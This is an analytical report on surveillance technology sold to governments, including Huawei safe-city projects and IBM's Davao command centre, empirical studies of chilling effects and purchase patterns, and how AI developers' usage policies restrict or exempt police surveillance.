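Wakabi said that smart cameras in Mozambique had reportedly been installed in areas with strong support for the opposition, which suggested targeted surveillance. This claim is about where the cameras are, not how the police use them. The locations could have an innocent explanation, because in many countries the opposition does best in large cities, which also have the most traffic and street crime. A fair test would compare districts that have similar crime, traffic and population but vote differently. If the opposition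 districts still had many more cameras, public safety alone would be unlikely to explain the locations. Mozambique has about 450 smart cameras, according to the IDS figures, so a researcher could map them all.

### IBM's command centre in Davao

In June 2012 IBM agreed to upgrade the police command centre in Davao City, in the southern Philippines, for 128 million pesos (about $3 million). The company said the upgrade would "further enhance public safety operations". Its head in the Philippines predicted that Davao would become "the safest city in the world", according to Inquirer's *IBM helps transform Davao into ‘intelligent’ city*.

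In 2009 Human Rights Watch reported that death squads in Davao were killing drug dealers, petty criminals and street children, in some cases with the involvement of police or officials. Rodrigo Duterte, later the country's president, was mayor at the time. His daughter Sara succeeded him and signed the IBM contract. Less than two months after she signed it, the national human rights commission condemned a "climate of impunity" in the city. Activists counted at least 213 further killings between 2013 and late 2016, which is when the IBM system went out of use, by one official's estimate. This account comes from The Intercept's *Inside the Video Surveillance Program IBM Built for Philippine Strongman Rodrigo Duterte* (2019).

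The software labelled people and cars on video by size, speed, colour and direction, so an operator could search for a suspect by description. It could also flag crowd behaviour and loitering. Local officials told The Intercept it had helped with anti-drug operations. The head of the city's emergency centre said it made investigations easier and could raise awareness of suspects' presence. A training officer said police used the cameras to catch people smoking or jaywalking.

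IBM says it never supplied face recognition to Davao's emergency centre. An IBM presentation from 2014 mentions a tool called Face Capture, which cuts faces out of live video and stores them for later analysis. The centre's head said that Davao planned to use the tool but never formally deployed it, yet a promotional video from 2015 appears to show it collecting pedestrians' faces. IBM's denial could be true even if Face capture was running, because detecting and storing a face is a different step from matching it to a name. However, the stored faces would have been useful to anyone with matching software from another supplier, and a local news report said that the centre had face recognition by 2014.

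No evidence connects the system to any particular killing. A former army consultant, speaking anonymously, said that it had helped police gather intelligence on the political opposition and that he could not rule out a role in the killings. A technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union explained how a search by description could lead police to someone who later ended up on a death list, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The record does show that IBM supplied the city's police with better means of finding suspects after a well-known organisation had linked the force to murders.

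A former IBM sales leader said that the allegations were "not in the news at all during those days", which is hard to accept given the 2009 report. IBM has since said that it opposes mass surveillance and violations of basic rights, and that it has not supplied technology to the centre since 2012. But the centre became fully operational only in June 2013, as MindaNews reported at the launch, and IBM would not tell The Intercept whether it had serviced the system after 2012.

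Davao also inspired the national project that the Philippine interior department planned from 2018 with Chinese finance. Officials said it would detect terrorist suspects by their faces and prevent crimes. Amado Picardal, a priest who had campaigned against the Davao killings and was in hiding, feared death squads would use it to find dissidents. A retired police commander dismissed such fears, asking how critics could be protesting if the country were a dictatorship. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch was also very concerned, but doubted that the Philippines had the money and expertise to copy all of China's surveillance. The government halted the project in 2022 for lack of funds. Picardal's fear was reasonable given the killings, but it is not evidence of abuse, because the government never completed the system.

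### The chilling effect

Surveillance can restrict political activity even if the police never arrest anyone. People may change their lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of being observed, for example by staying away from a rally or no longer phoning a journalist. This is called a chilling effect. A broken camera may deter people as effectively as a working one if they believe it can identify them.

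Some governments advertise their systems. In February 2017, during a violent crisis in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the government announced a Huawei contract on the front page of its main newspaper. The contract was for 1,500 cameras, 2,000 portable listening devices with cameras and nine command centres, according to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. The announcement may have been meant to reassure people or to intimidate them, and it could easily have done both.

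Measuring a chilling effect requires knowing what people would have done without the surveillance. The legal scholar Daniel Solove pointed out that the main evidence is often a person's own claim to have felt deterred, which anyone can make, and that firmer proof may be impossible to produce. Courts therefore tend to hear a one-sided account, because police can describe the criminals they caught but nobody can identify all the people who stayed at home.

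For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. They chose opposition members, human rights defenders, civil-society leaders and journalists who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They asked about concrete experiences and what each person had done differently afterwards, then looked for patterns across the answers.

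In both countries, people commonly censored themselves, avoided anyone they believed the state was watching, and trusted their colleagues less, which made it harder to organise. Murray and colleagues argue that such a consistent pattern is stronger evidence than one person's claim. They also cite *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) to argue that people often change what they do without giving it up altogether. For example, someone may still attend protests but no longer speak, which a count of protesters would not show.

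The researchers interviewed only people with a reason to fear surveillance, so the results cannot show what share of Ugandans feel deterred. The sample also excludes people who had quit politics altogether out of fear, which could make the effect look smaller than it is. Most participants had faced both physical and digital surveillance, and the researchers consider it untenable to isolate the effect of one technology. Wakabi co-wrote this study and co-edited the IDS study, so the two do not give fully independent support for the claim that surveillance deters activists.

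Other researchers have measured behaviour directly. Some found that people searched less for sensitive topics online after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US and its allies in 2013. This method doesn't rely on memory, but a drop in searches is little evidence of how much members of a political group trust each other. Researchers running a trial of street cameras' effect on crime could also survey residents and count attendance at public meetings. They would have to protect respondents' identities very well, because people with the most to fear are the least likely to answer honestly.

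### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of purchases. The economists started with the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, then searched company websites and news reports for further deals, including those of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Research assistants checked the results. The economists found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

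China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or about 15% of the total, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18.2 deals each compared with 8.5. China accounted for about a quarter of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies, but less than a tenth of those in mature democracies.

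Richer countries buy more technology of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products such as robots and drones. In simplified form, their measure of political bias is

bias = (AI to less democratic countries − AI to democracies) − (other products to less democratic countries − other products to democracies)

Each term is the probability that the exporter sells that product to a country of that type, adjusted for the buyer's income and distance. For China the bias was 22 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points. For the United States it was close to zero. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, which is surprising given how many safe-city systems depend on Chinese state loans.

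The economists also examined when governments buy. They took counts of unrest from GDELT, a database of events reported in the world's news, and compared each country with itself in other years. Among autocracies and weak democracies, when unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. They found no such pattern for US surveillance AI, for China's other advanced products or among mature democracies. The statistical evidence is fairly thin, because the simplest estimate misses the usual 5% threshold for significance and those with more controls only just reach it.

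A purchase in a year of unrest may also have an innocent motive. The study's measure of unrest includes assaults and mass violence as well as protests, official demands and expressions of disapproval. Kenya bought its cameras after al-Shabaab's attack on Westgate, when a government could have wanted them for better protection. Separating terrorist attacks from peaceful protests in the data would show which leads governments to buy.

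Election quality declined more in countries that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One of 21 such countries became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that imported less. With so few cases, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Election quality declined similarly in countries that bought US systems during unrest, though this estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's decision to tighten control. Their study therefore shows what kind of government buys the technology, but does not separate the technology's effect from the government's.

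### What happens after a Huawei project

Carter and Carter, two US political scientists, tried to measure how Huawei projects affect repression. They used AidData's records of 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They took their measures of repression from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate every country. These ratings cover internet filtering, internet shutdowns, monitoring of social media and arrests for online posts, but not street cameras.

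Their method, generalised synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in a country without the project. For Ethiopia, for example, the researchers first find common patterns in how repression changed in autocracies that received no Huawei project. They then measure how closely Ethiopia's earlier record followed each pattern and use that to predict its later ratings. The effect is the gap between the actual and predicted ratings. They estimate it separately for autocracies and democracies, controlling for protests, coup attempts, elections and income.

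The table gives the average effect of projects worth at least $1 million, with the standard error in brackets. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Type of repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.40 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.05) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.14) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.14) |
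| Arrests for online content | 0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.18) |

The average autocracy scores 0.94 for internet filtering and the average democracy −1.28, so the effect in autocracies is substantial, at nearly a fifth of the gap between them. Carter and Carter found no similar rise after other kinds of Chinese assistance or after a general expansion of internet access. This makes it less likely that the experts assumed repression had risen wherever they saw a large Chinese presence.

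The contrast between autocracies and democracies is clearest for shutdowns and much weaker for social media monitoring. Monitoring rose by 0.20 in democracies and 0.40 in autocracies, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be the same. In a further analysis, democracies with weak courts, media and civil society used more shutdowns and monitoring after Huawei projects. Institutions that can stop a government may therefore protect people more than its classification as a democracy does.

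This study comes closer to separating the effect of the technology from that of the government. It compares each country with a prediction based partly on its own past, so buying from Huawei does not appear to increase repression merely because the buyer was always repressive. But a ruler who decides to crack down may order new equipment and more arrests in the same year, and the study would then attribute the extra arrests to the equipment. The controls for protests and coups account for only some of these cases.

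Researchers could solve this by comparing governments that wanted the same system but, for unrelated reasons, did not all get a working one. Nigeria's idle network and the Philippines' halted project are possible examples, but researchers would need many more and would have to show that the failures had nothing to do with politics.

The results apply only indirectly to safe cities. About 90% of the money went to communications, and because of Huawei's secrecy the researchers could not tell which contracts included cameras. They expect safe-city equipment to carry a greater risk than computer training for students, for example, but cannot test that with their data. Because of the same secrecy, some countries in the comparison group probably had unrecorded Huawei projects, which would make the estimate smaller than the true effect.

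### Chinese influence or local demand

Researchers disagree about whether these purchases spread China's way of governing or mainly serve aims the buyers already had. Beraja and colleagues lean towards the first view. Chinese police forces bought face recognition partly to suppress unrest and gave the companies data to train it on, and those companies then became more likely to export. The product may suit autocrats abroad because its developers designed it for an autocratic government.

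In the DFRLab paper, Bulelani Jili criticises research for concentrating on the supplier's ambitions and ignoring the local features that drive adoption. The media scholar Iginio Gagliardone likewise stresses local institutions and agency. Hillman and McCalpin's count of Huawei agreements for CSIS fits this view, since a country's income predicted a purchase about as strongly as its level of freedom did. Carter and Carter also found that larger populations, lower incomes and existing Chinese aid predicted Huawei projects, but that regime type did not after they controlled for other factors.

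Carter and Carter's finding may not contradict the political bias in the trade data, because the two studies count different things. Their projects are mostly telecommunications, which any poor country with a large population might want, while Beraja and colleagues counted face recognition and similar products. Regime type could well matter a lot for surveillance but little for phone networks.

Each account makes predictions that better records could test.

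| Evidence | If Chinese supply is the main cause | If local demand is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of purchases | They follow Chinese loan offers and sales visits | They follow protests, attacks or elections at home |
| Loss of the Chinese supplier | The government buys less surveillance | It buys similar systems elsewhere |
| Origin of intrusive functions | The supplier's first proposal | The buyer's own request |
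| Repression after a change of supplier | It changes noticeably | It stays much the same |

The link between unrest and the timing of purchases supports local demand as an explanation, though the choice of Chinese over US systems in those years suggests that the supplier matters too. Uganda's history also points to local demand. Before the 2016 election, Museveni's government bought technology from Gamma Group, a British company, and reportedly used it to spy on opponents, according to the AI Incident Database. In the Philippines, Davao's authorities bought from IBM and later switched to an in-house system. The national government then considered Huawei for its countrywide project.

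The best evidence of Chinese influence concerns the help Chinese companies gave governments in using the systems. Carter and Carter cite reports that Huawei engineers shared an office with Ugandan police and helped Zambian security forces track journalists and intercept their messages. In Venezuela, ZTE helped build a national identity card linked to records of voting and party membership. A Venezuelan technical adviser said that "what we saw in China changed everything" and that officials were looking for "citizen control". China gave those officials a model and the means to copy it, but the adviser's remark does not show whether they wanted such control before seeing that model.

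On present evidence, local demand better explains why security forces turn these systems on their opponents, while Chinese supply helps to explain how governments with little money or expertise can have them. Huawei's equipment can be up to 30% cheaper than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies. The Africa-China Reporting Project finds it unsurprising that both explanations persist, given how little evidence there is on the political results of Chinese digital investment. The most useful further evidence would be buyers' original requests and suppliers' first proposals, which would show who first suggested the intrusive functions. Even these might not settle the question where the buyer and supplier planned a project together, as Kenya's ICT ministry and Huawei did at Konza.

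## What AI developers' policies forbid and whom they exempt

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, whose AI models other companies build into their own products, all restrict surveillance in their usage policies. Anthropic's prohibitions are the broadest and cover most of what safe-city systems do. OpenAI forbids live face recognition in public places and decides on other police uses case by case. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can make exceptions for governments, and neither has committed to publishing them.

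A usage policy affects a surveillance system only if the system contains the developer's model or engineers used the model to build it. Face watch lists and number-plate alerts need no general-purpose model, and Hikvision and Dahua market their own models for searching video. Developers can also change or waive their policies, because these are private rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers choose the prohibited uses themselves and write them into their terms of service or model licences.

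### Anthropic's prohibitions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude models, including customers who use them through a cloud provider or reseller and the end users of products that contain them. A police force that buys a system containing Claude must follow the policy even if it has never dealt with Anthropic.

Four of the prohibitions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bear directly on a safe city:

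- making or suggesting law-enforcement decisions, such as whom to investigate, arrest or charge;
- tracking people or their property without their consent, which includes face recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations;
- building or improving the surveillance capabilities of systems designed for these uses;
- any law-enforcement application that violates or impairs people's liberty, civil liberties or human rights.

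The rule on building systems also covers products that don't contain Claude. An engineer who used Claude to write code for a police face-matching program would break the rule, even though the finished program would run without any Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also forbids customers to have an agent, an AI program that carries out tasks by itself, use face-recognition software or websites, so an agent may not pass a photograph to another company's matcher.

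The policy still permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, and legal research by police and courts, provided that neither serves a prohibited purpose. Counting vehicles at a junction is aggregated analysis, but recording their number plates to track where the drivers go is not. Predictive policing is harder to classify. A forecast of burglaries by street names no one, but Anthropic prohibits predictive policing without distinguishing forecasts about places from forecasts about people.

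Anthropic announced the new text in October. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and some draw on misuse for surveillance it had observed over the past year. In an addition that is especially important for street cameras, the tracking rule now expressly covers "analysis of previously collected data". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that searching old records for a particular person therefore counts as much as following that person live. Without those words, a police force could have argued that it was only consulting an archive.

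Cornelißen also notes that Anthropic has clarified which companies it excludes because of their location or ownership. These exclusions probably keep Claude out of systems that Huawei or ZTE assemble, whatever the systems do.

### OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Customers may never use the company's services for "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", which includes live face recognition on street cameras. They also may not build face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. Any other law-enforcement use needs OpenAI's review and approval.

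The approval requirement for police is new. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence purposes but did not mention law enforcement. Under that version, a police force could have used a model to draft reports without asking OpenAI, as long as it followed the other rules. OpenAI now has a chance to refuse such uses, but it also has an established procedure for approving them.

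OpenAI's standard rule on live face recognition is stricter than European law. The EU's AI Act lets police use it in public where strictly necessary to find missing persons or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to identify suspects in certain crimes. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices requirements* lists these exceptions for customers, but the company's own prohibition includes none of them.

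The April 2025 version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct forbids face recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". Its rule for law enforcement worldwide is narrower and forbids live face recognition on mobile cameras, such as those on an officer's uniform or dashboard, when police use it to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The worldwide rule does not mention fixed cameras, which safe cities mostly use.

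Two of Microsoft's general rules narrow the difference between what it allows US police and police elsewhere to do. The first forbids all customers to identify people in real time, or track them persistently, without valid consent, which should also cover live face recognition on fixed cameras. The second forbids identifying people by their faces unless Microsoft has approved the customer for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. The remaining difference therefore mainly concerns searches after the event. Microsoft could approve a police force in Conakry to compare recorded faces with a database, but under its code it cannot approve the same search for the police in Chicago. The US rule also does not cover federal agencies such as the FBI.

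The wording about US police dates from May 2024. An earlier version of the terms for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service prohibited face identification by any user, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Microsoft can revise the code again at any time and holds customers to the latest version, so a buyer should check the current text before signing.

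Microsoft's code also generally bars customers from inferring sensitive information about people without explicit consent. It exempts lawful use by police and other officials "subject to judicial oversight in a jurisdiction that maintains a fair and independent judiciary". This condition would be useful in more policies because it directly addresses weak oversight, although the code does not specify who decides whether a country's judges are independent.

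Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* is much briefer on surveillance. It prohibits content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" and lists using biometrics "without legally-required consent" as an example of violating people's rights. The word "legally" weakens the biometric rule in countries where police don't need consent, though the tracking rule has no such qualification. Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, but not for policing.

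Customers can download Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 and run it themselves, but the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires them to follow a separate use policy. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies and their partners to send a detailed request if the licence or the policy currently prohibits what they want to do.

### An invented tender

Suppose an interior ministry, in a country with no law on public cameras, invites bids for a system in its capital. It wants six functions:

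1. forecasts of congestion, based on vehicle counts;
2. a search tool that finds people in recorded video from a typed description;
3. live alerts when a listed number plate passes a camera;
4. software that matches live and recorded faces to the national identity register;
5. drafts of police reports, based on officers' notes;
6. monitoring of named people's social media accounts for threats to public order.

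An integrator, the company that assembles the system, proposes to use one developer's models wherever it can. The table shows how each developer's standard terms apply, before any exemption, and quotes the words that decide the result.

| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft (April 2025) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion forecasts | Allowed: "aggregated or anonymized analysis" | Allowed: no prohibition applies | Allowed: no prohibition applies | Allowed: no prohibition applies |
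| Text search of video | Barred: "through analysis of previously collected data" | Needs approval: "without our review and approval" | Unclear: "persistent tracking of the individual" | Unclear: "Tracks or monitors people" |
| Number-plate alerts | Barred: "a person or their property" | Needs approval: "without our review and approval" | Barred: "ongoing surveillance" | Unclear: "Tracks or monitors people" |
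| Face matching to the register | Barred: "facial recognition" | Barred: "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | Live, barred: "real-time or near real-time identification"; recorded, needs approval: "approved by Microsoft" | Barred: "Tracks or monitors people without their consent" |
| Drafts of police reports | Unclear: "Make or suggest decisions in law enforcement" | Needs approval: "without our review and approval" | Allowed with "appropriate human oversight" | Allowed: no prohibition applies |
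| Social media monitoring | Barred: "online activities, communications, or associations" | Needs approval: "without our review and approval" | Barred: "ongoing surveillance" | Barred: "Tracks or monitors people without their consent" |

Several of these answers depend on details that a real tender might leave out. It is unclear whether Microsoft's and Google's terms allow text search, because neither makes clear whether a single search of a recording counts as tracking. If the police used the tool to follow someone from camera to camera for a week, both companies' rules would probably forbid it. A search for lorries blocking a bus lane would be much less of a problem.

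Number-plate alerts follow cars, and it is unclear whether that counts as following people. Anthropic's rule mentions property, so it covers the car. Microsoft's rule covers surveillance that uses any of a person's data, and a plate is personal data once the police can look up the owner. Google's published rule mentions only people. Anthropic's rule is hard to apply to a stolen car, because the owner would consent to the search but the thief, whose movements the police would be following, would not.

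The relevant OpenAI rule for recorded faces is the one on databases. Citizens gave the register their photographs to get an identity card, and that is not consent to a face-recognition database. A ministry might argue that the register already exists and the software only searches it. OpenAI would have to decide whether to accept that argument, and even if it did, it would still have to approve the search as a law-enforcement use.

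Police reports are the hardest item to classify under Anthropic's policy. Correcting the grammar in an officer's notes involves no decision, but a model doing that work might also suggest one by adding "the suspect should be detained". Anthropic wrote in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it still supported "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases" for law enforcement. The 2026 list of permitted activities includes legal research by police but does not mention reports, so an integrator would be wise to get an answer in writing.

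Under Anthropic's policy, a ministry's weekly count of social media posts about fuel prices would be permitted as aggregated analysis if no names or accounts were attached. But the policy withdraws that permission if the results serve a prohibited purpose, such as choosing which organisers to track. It also forbids identifying content for a government to censor. OpenAI could approve some monitoring, but its rule against classifying individuals by their social behaviour would still apply unless OpenAI granted an exception.

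The integrator could also avoid most of these problems by using Claude for the congestion forecasts, an OpenAI model for the reports if OpenAI approved, and a camera maker's own software for the other four functions. This would give the ministry everything it asked for without breaking any developer's rules, provided that nobody had used a restricted model to build the camera maker's software. The ministry could then truthfully announce that its American AI supplier prohibits face recognition. Under the safety-washing test of support, that statement should be given no weight, because the prohibition would not apply to the software that recognises faces.

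### How governments obtain exemptions

Anthropic's policy lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. The contract's restrictions and safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to limit the harms the policy addresses. The clause does not limit such contracts to the United States or to democracies, or require Anthropic to consult anyone outside the company.

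Anthropic's publicly described example is from the United States. In 2024 it made Claude available to US government and intelligence customers through Amazon's cloud services, and its *Expanding access to Claude for government* set out exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, uncover sabotage campaigns or give early warning of military activity. All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on censorship and disinformation. The exceptions applied only to models that Anthropic rated at level 2 on its scale of AI risk.

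Government buyers without such a contract remain under the general policy. Anthropic's terms for customers of Carahsoft, which resells software to US agencies, require them to follow the Usage Policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service.

Matching restrictions to a customer's legal authorities makes sense where the law limits what the police may do, but works badly where such law is missing, as in nearly all of the 11 African countries in the IDS study. A police force there could claim very wide authority because no statute limits it. Anthropic would then have to write the missing limits into the contract.

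OpenAI grants each exemption for a specific partner, use and set of conditions, after considering who the partner is, what it proposes to do, which safeguards apply and what it promises about compliance. The company can make exceptions to "certain restrictions", but its policy does not list those restrictions. It is therefore unclear whether a favoured government could get permission even for live face recognition, which the same policy forbids customers ever to use.

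In its principles for national security partnerships, which also cover law enforcement, OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but says that being an ally is not enough. It also considers democratic governance, respect for human rights and whether anyone can meaningfully oversee the customer. It commits not to deploy powerful AI where no appropriate body can provide that oversight. Applied strictly, this commitment would exclude most governments that buy safe-city systems without independent oversight.

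The principles leave room for a looser reading, because OpenAI acknowledges that some important US partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and that strategic alignment may count in their favour, though it should not decide the matter alone. A Gulf monarchy with close military ties to Washington might qualify on that basis. OpenAI expects its decisions to form a kind of case law, but it promises to share those precedents only within the company, so outsiders could not tell whether it had treated similar governments alike.

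### Anthropic's refusal in 2025

A developer whose policy allows exemptions can still refuse to grant them, and Anthropic has reportedly refused one to the US government. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that the company had turned down contractors who worked with US federal law-enforcement agencies and wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's policy also limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use the models.

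The account comes from two senior Trump administration officials who spoke anonymously, and Anthropic declined to comment. The officials were complaining about the company, so they had little reason to invent a principled refusal, though they may have exaggerated the inconvenience. They said Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. If so, the contractors could not easily switch to another model, and the refusal had a practical effect.

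The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively according to politics, and that its vague terms allowed it to interpret them broadly. One of them added that the company was in effect passing moral judgement on how law-enforcement agencies do their jobs. Albergotti noted that Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law-enforcement context, whereas OpenAI's rule at the time prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that lawful police monitoring was allowed.

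The complaint about vagueness had some basis. A month earlier, Anthropic had reworded its law-enforcement rules because the previous list of exceptions made it hard to tell which uses were allowed. The 2026 policy is more specific because it names face recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in investigations. It does not resolve the charge of selective enforcement, which outsiders could assess only if Anthropic published its refusals and exemptions.

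The episode gives some reason to expect that Anthropic would also refuse a foreign interior ministry, since turning down a small overseas customer would hurt it much less than annoying the White House. But a foreign police force that buys through an integrator may never ask for an exception, as the contractors openly did.

### "U.S. persons" and "mass domestic surveillance"

Surveillance was also an issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, in early 2026. Anthropic would not accept contracts that allowed mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and published parts of the contract.

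OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". In US surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is broadly a citizen or permanent resident. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language that forbids the department to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covers tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sources.

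OpenAI's principles instead define mass domestic surveillance as surveillance by a government "of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". This definition applies to any government and covers non-citizens as well as citizens, so the two texts protect different people.

| Situation | Contract language on "U.S. persons" | Principle on "mass domestic surveillance" |
|---|---|---|
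| The US department monitors US citizens at home | Applies | Applies if the surveillance meets OpenAI's definition |
| The US department monitors Ugandans in Kampala | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the surveillance is foreign |
| Ugandan police monitor people in Kampala with an OpenAI model | Does not apply, because Uganda is not a party | Applies if the surveillance meets OpenAI's definition |

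The protection for "U.S. persons" does not help someone in Kampala, whichever government is watching. The contract requires the US department to have a defined foreign intelligence purpose when it handles private information for intelligence work, but an agency can have such a purpose for handling information about many people abroad. The principle on domestic surveillance offers more protection because it would apply to Uganda's police if they became a customer.

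How much a ban on mass surveillance covers depends on how it is defined. OpenAI rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, but a government with a compliant parliament can authorise almost anything. The word "mass" also limits the ban, since police who add the number plates of twenty opposition organisers to a watch list are monitoring only a few people. OpenAI's ban on retaliation against people for "the lawful exercise of rights" fits the watch-list example better. But police can usually find an offence to allege, as the road-use and disease allegations against the Kalangala campaigners suggest. A company that relied on the police account of that case would have taken it for ordinary law enforcement.

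People under surveillance also cannot enforce either text, because the contract is between OpenAI and a US department, and the principles are a company's statement about its own conduct. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly, and accepts reports of misuse from others. A resident of Kampala could send such a report, but would first have to find out that the police were using an OpenAI model.

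Anthropic's general policy, as written, protects foreigners better than either OpenAI text because its tracking rule covers "a person" of any nationality in any country. But when Anthropic grants an exemption for foreign intelligence analysis, it reduces protection mostly for foreigners, by definition.

### The case for exemptions and the replies to it

OpenAI's main argument is that governments that answer to their people, not "a small group of private actors", should decide when protecting the public requires intruding on privacy. It also argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and should not go without it while their adversaries use it freely.

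This is a reasonable argument for letting an elected government, supervised by courts and a free press, overrule a company's preferences. It does not extend to the typical buyer of a safe-city system, because OpenAI requires the government to be accountable and to act within a democratic rule-of-law framework, and a ministry that nobody supervises does not meet that condition. The argument is also weaker for surveillance abroad, since Ugandans cannot vote out an American administration that monitors them.

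Anthropic argues that carefully chosen exceptions do good, for example by helping to fight human trafficking or giving diplomats time to prevent an attack. Those benefits could be large, but vendors cite the same aims when selling almost any surveillance system. "Combating trafficking" could become as broad as Guinea's "public security" if a contract did not specify which data may be used, which searches are allowed and who may run them.

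The search for a missing child is a harder case for anyone who opposes all exemptions, because Anthropic's standard policy would forbid police to use face recognition in it, and many people would find that indefensible. The exceptions in EU law show that a narrower rule is possible. Even so, the cameras would have to scan every passer-by to find one face, and the network would remain after the search, so an exemption for emergencies needs a rule about who switches the system off.

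Some critics think that developers exempt too little. Albergotti compares AI with ordinary office software. An agency that buys Microsoft Office can use Excel to track weapons or pencils without worrying about the difference, but one that pays for an AI model may later discover that it cannot use the model for part of its work. This is a fair complaint about unclear terms and a good reason to settle them before purchase. But some AI models can search a city's video for a man in a red jacket, which Excel cannot do, and Microsoft's restrictions on its own AI services go well beyond requiring customers to obey the law.

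Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about whether contract language can hold a government to a developer's limits. According to OpenAI, Anthropic did not believe the contracts it had seen from the department would uphold its two restrictions. OpenAI replied that the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal, and that OpenAI's own contract refers to the surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the terms. This could preserve real protections in the United States, but the same kind of contract with a country that has no surveillance law would leave that gap in place.

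Secrecy is the easiest of these problems to fix. Governments have good reasons to hide the targets of an investigation, but few to hide that a police force has an exemption. A developer could publish the name of each exempted agency, the functions it may use, the law that authorises their use and when the exemption expires. Local courts, journalists and opposition parties would then know what to ask about, without the developer revealing anything about a particular case.

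## Whether developers can detect and stop prohibited use

OpenAI and Anthropic have both closed the accounts of people they caught using their models for state surveillance. A ban stops a customer from using that developer's model, at least until the customer opens another account, but it does not stop a finished system that runs without that model. In Mali, one consultant used Anthropic's Claude to design a national phone-surveillance platform. The state intelligence service runs the platform on its own machines with other models, so banning the consultant did not affect it. Whether a developer can detect or stop a prohibited use depends mostly on how its model reaches the police.

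### Four routes from the developer to the police

| Route | Who knows the end user | Who can see the use | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access: the police have an account with the developer | The developer, if the account details are true | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud reseller: the police rent the model from a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, as far as its contract allows; the developer perhaps not at all | The cloud company, or the developer if their agreement allows it |
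| Integrator's product: the police buy a system that contains the model | The integrator | The integrator; the developer may see requests without knowing whose they are | The integrator can cut off one buyer; the developer may have to cut off the integrator and all its buyers |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | Nobody outside, unless an integrator installed it | The buyer | Nobody outside |

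When customers access a model directly through its developer, the developer can screen their requests, refuse them or block the account. A cloud company that resells the model may keep its customers' requests from the developer. The developer then has to rely on the cloud company's checks or ask the customer, which Anthropic's terms for Carahsoft's customers allow it to do.

An integrator might serve twenty cities from a single account. The developer would see all their requests mixed together and could not easily tell a police force's requests from a fire service's. Closing the account would cut off both. A contract could require the integrator to name each end user and label its requests, so that the developer could cut off one city without affecting the others.

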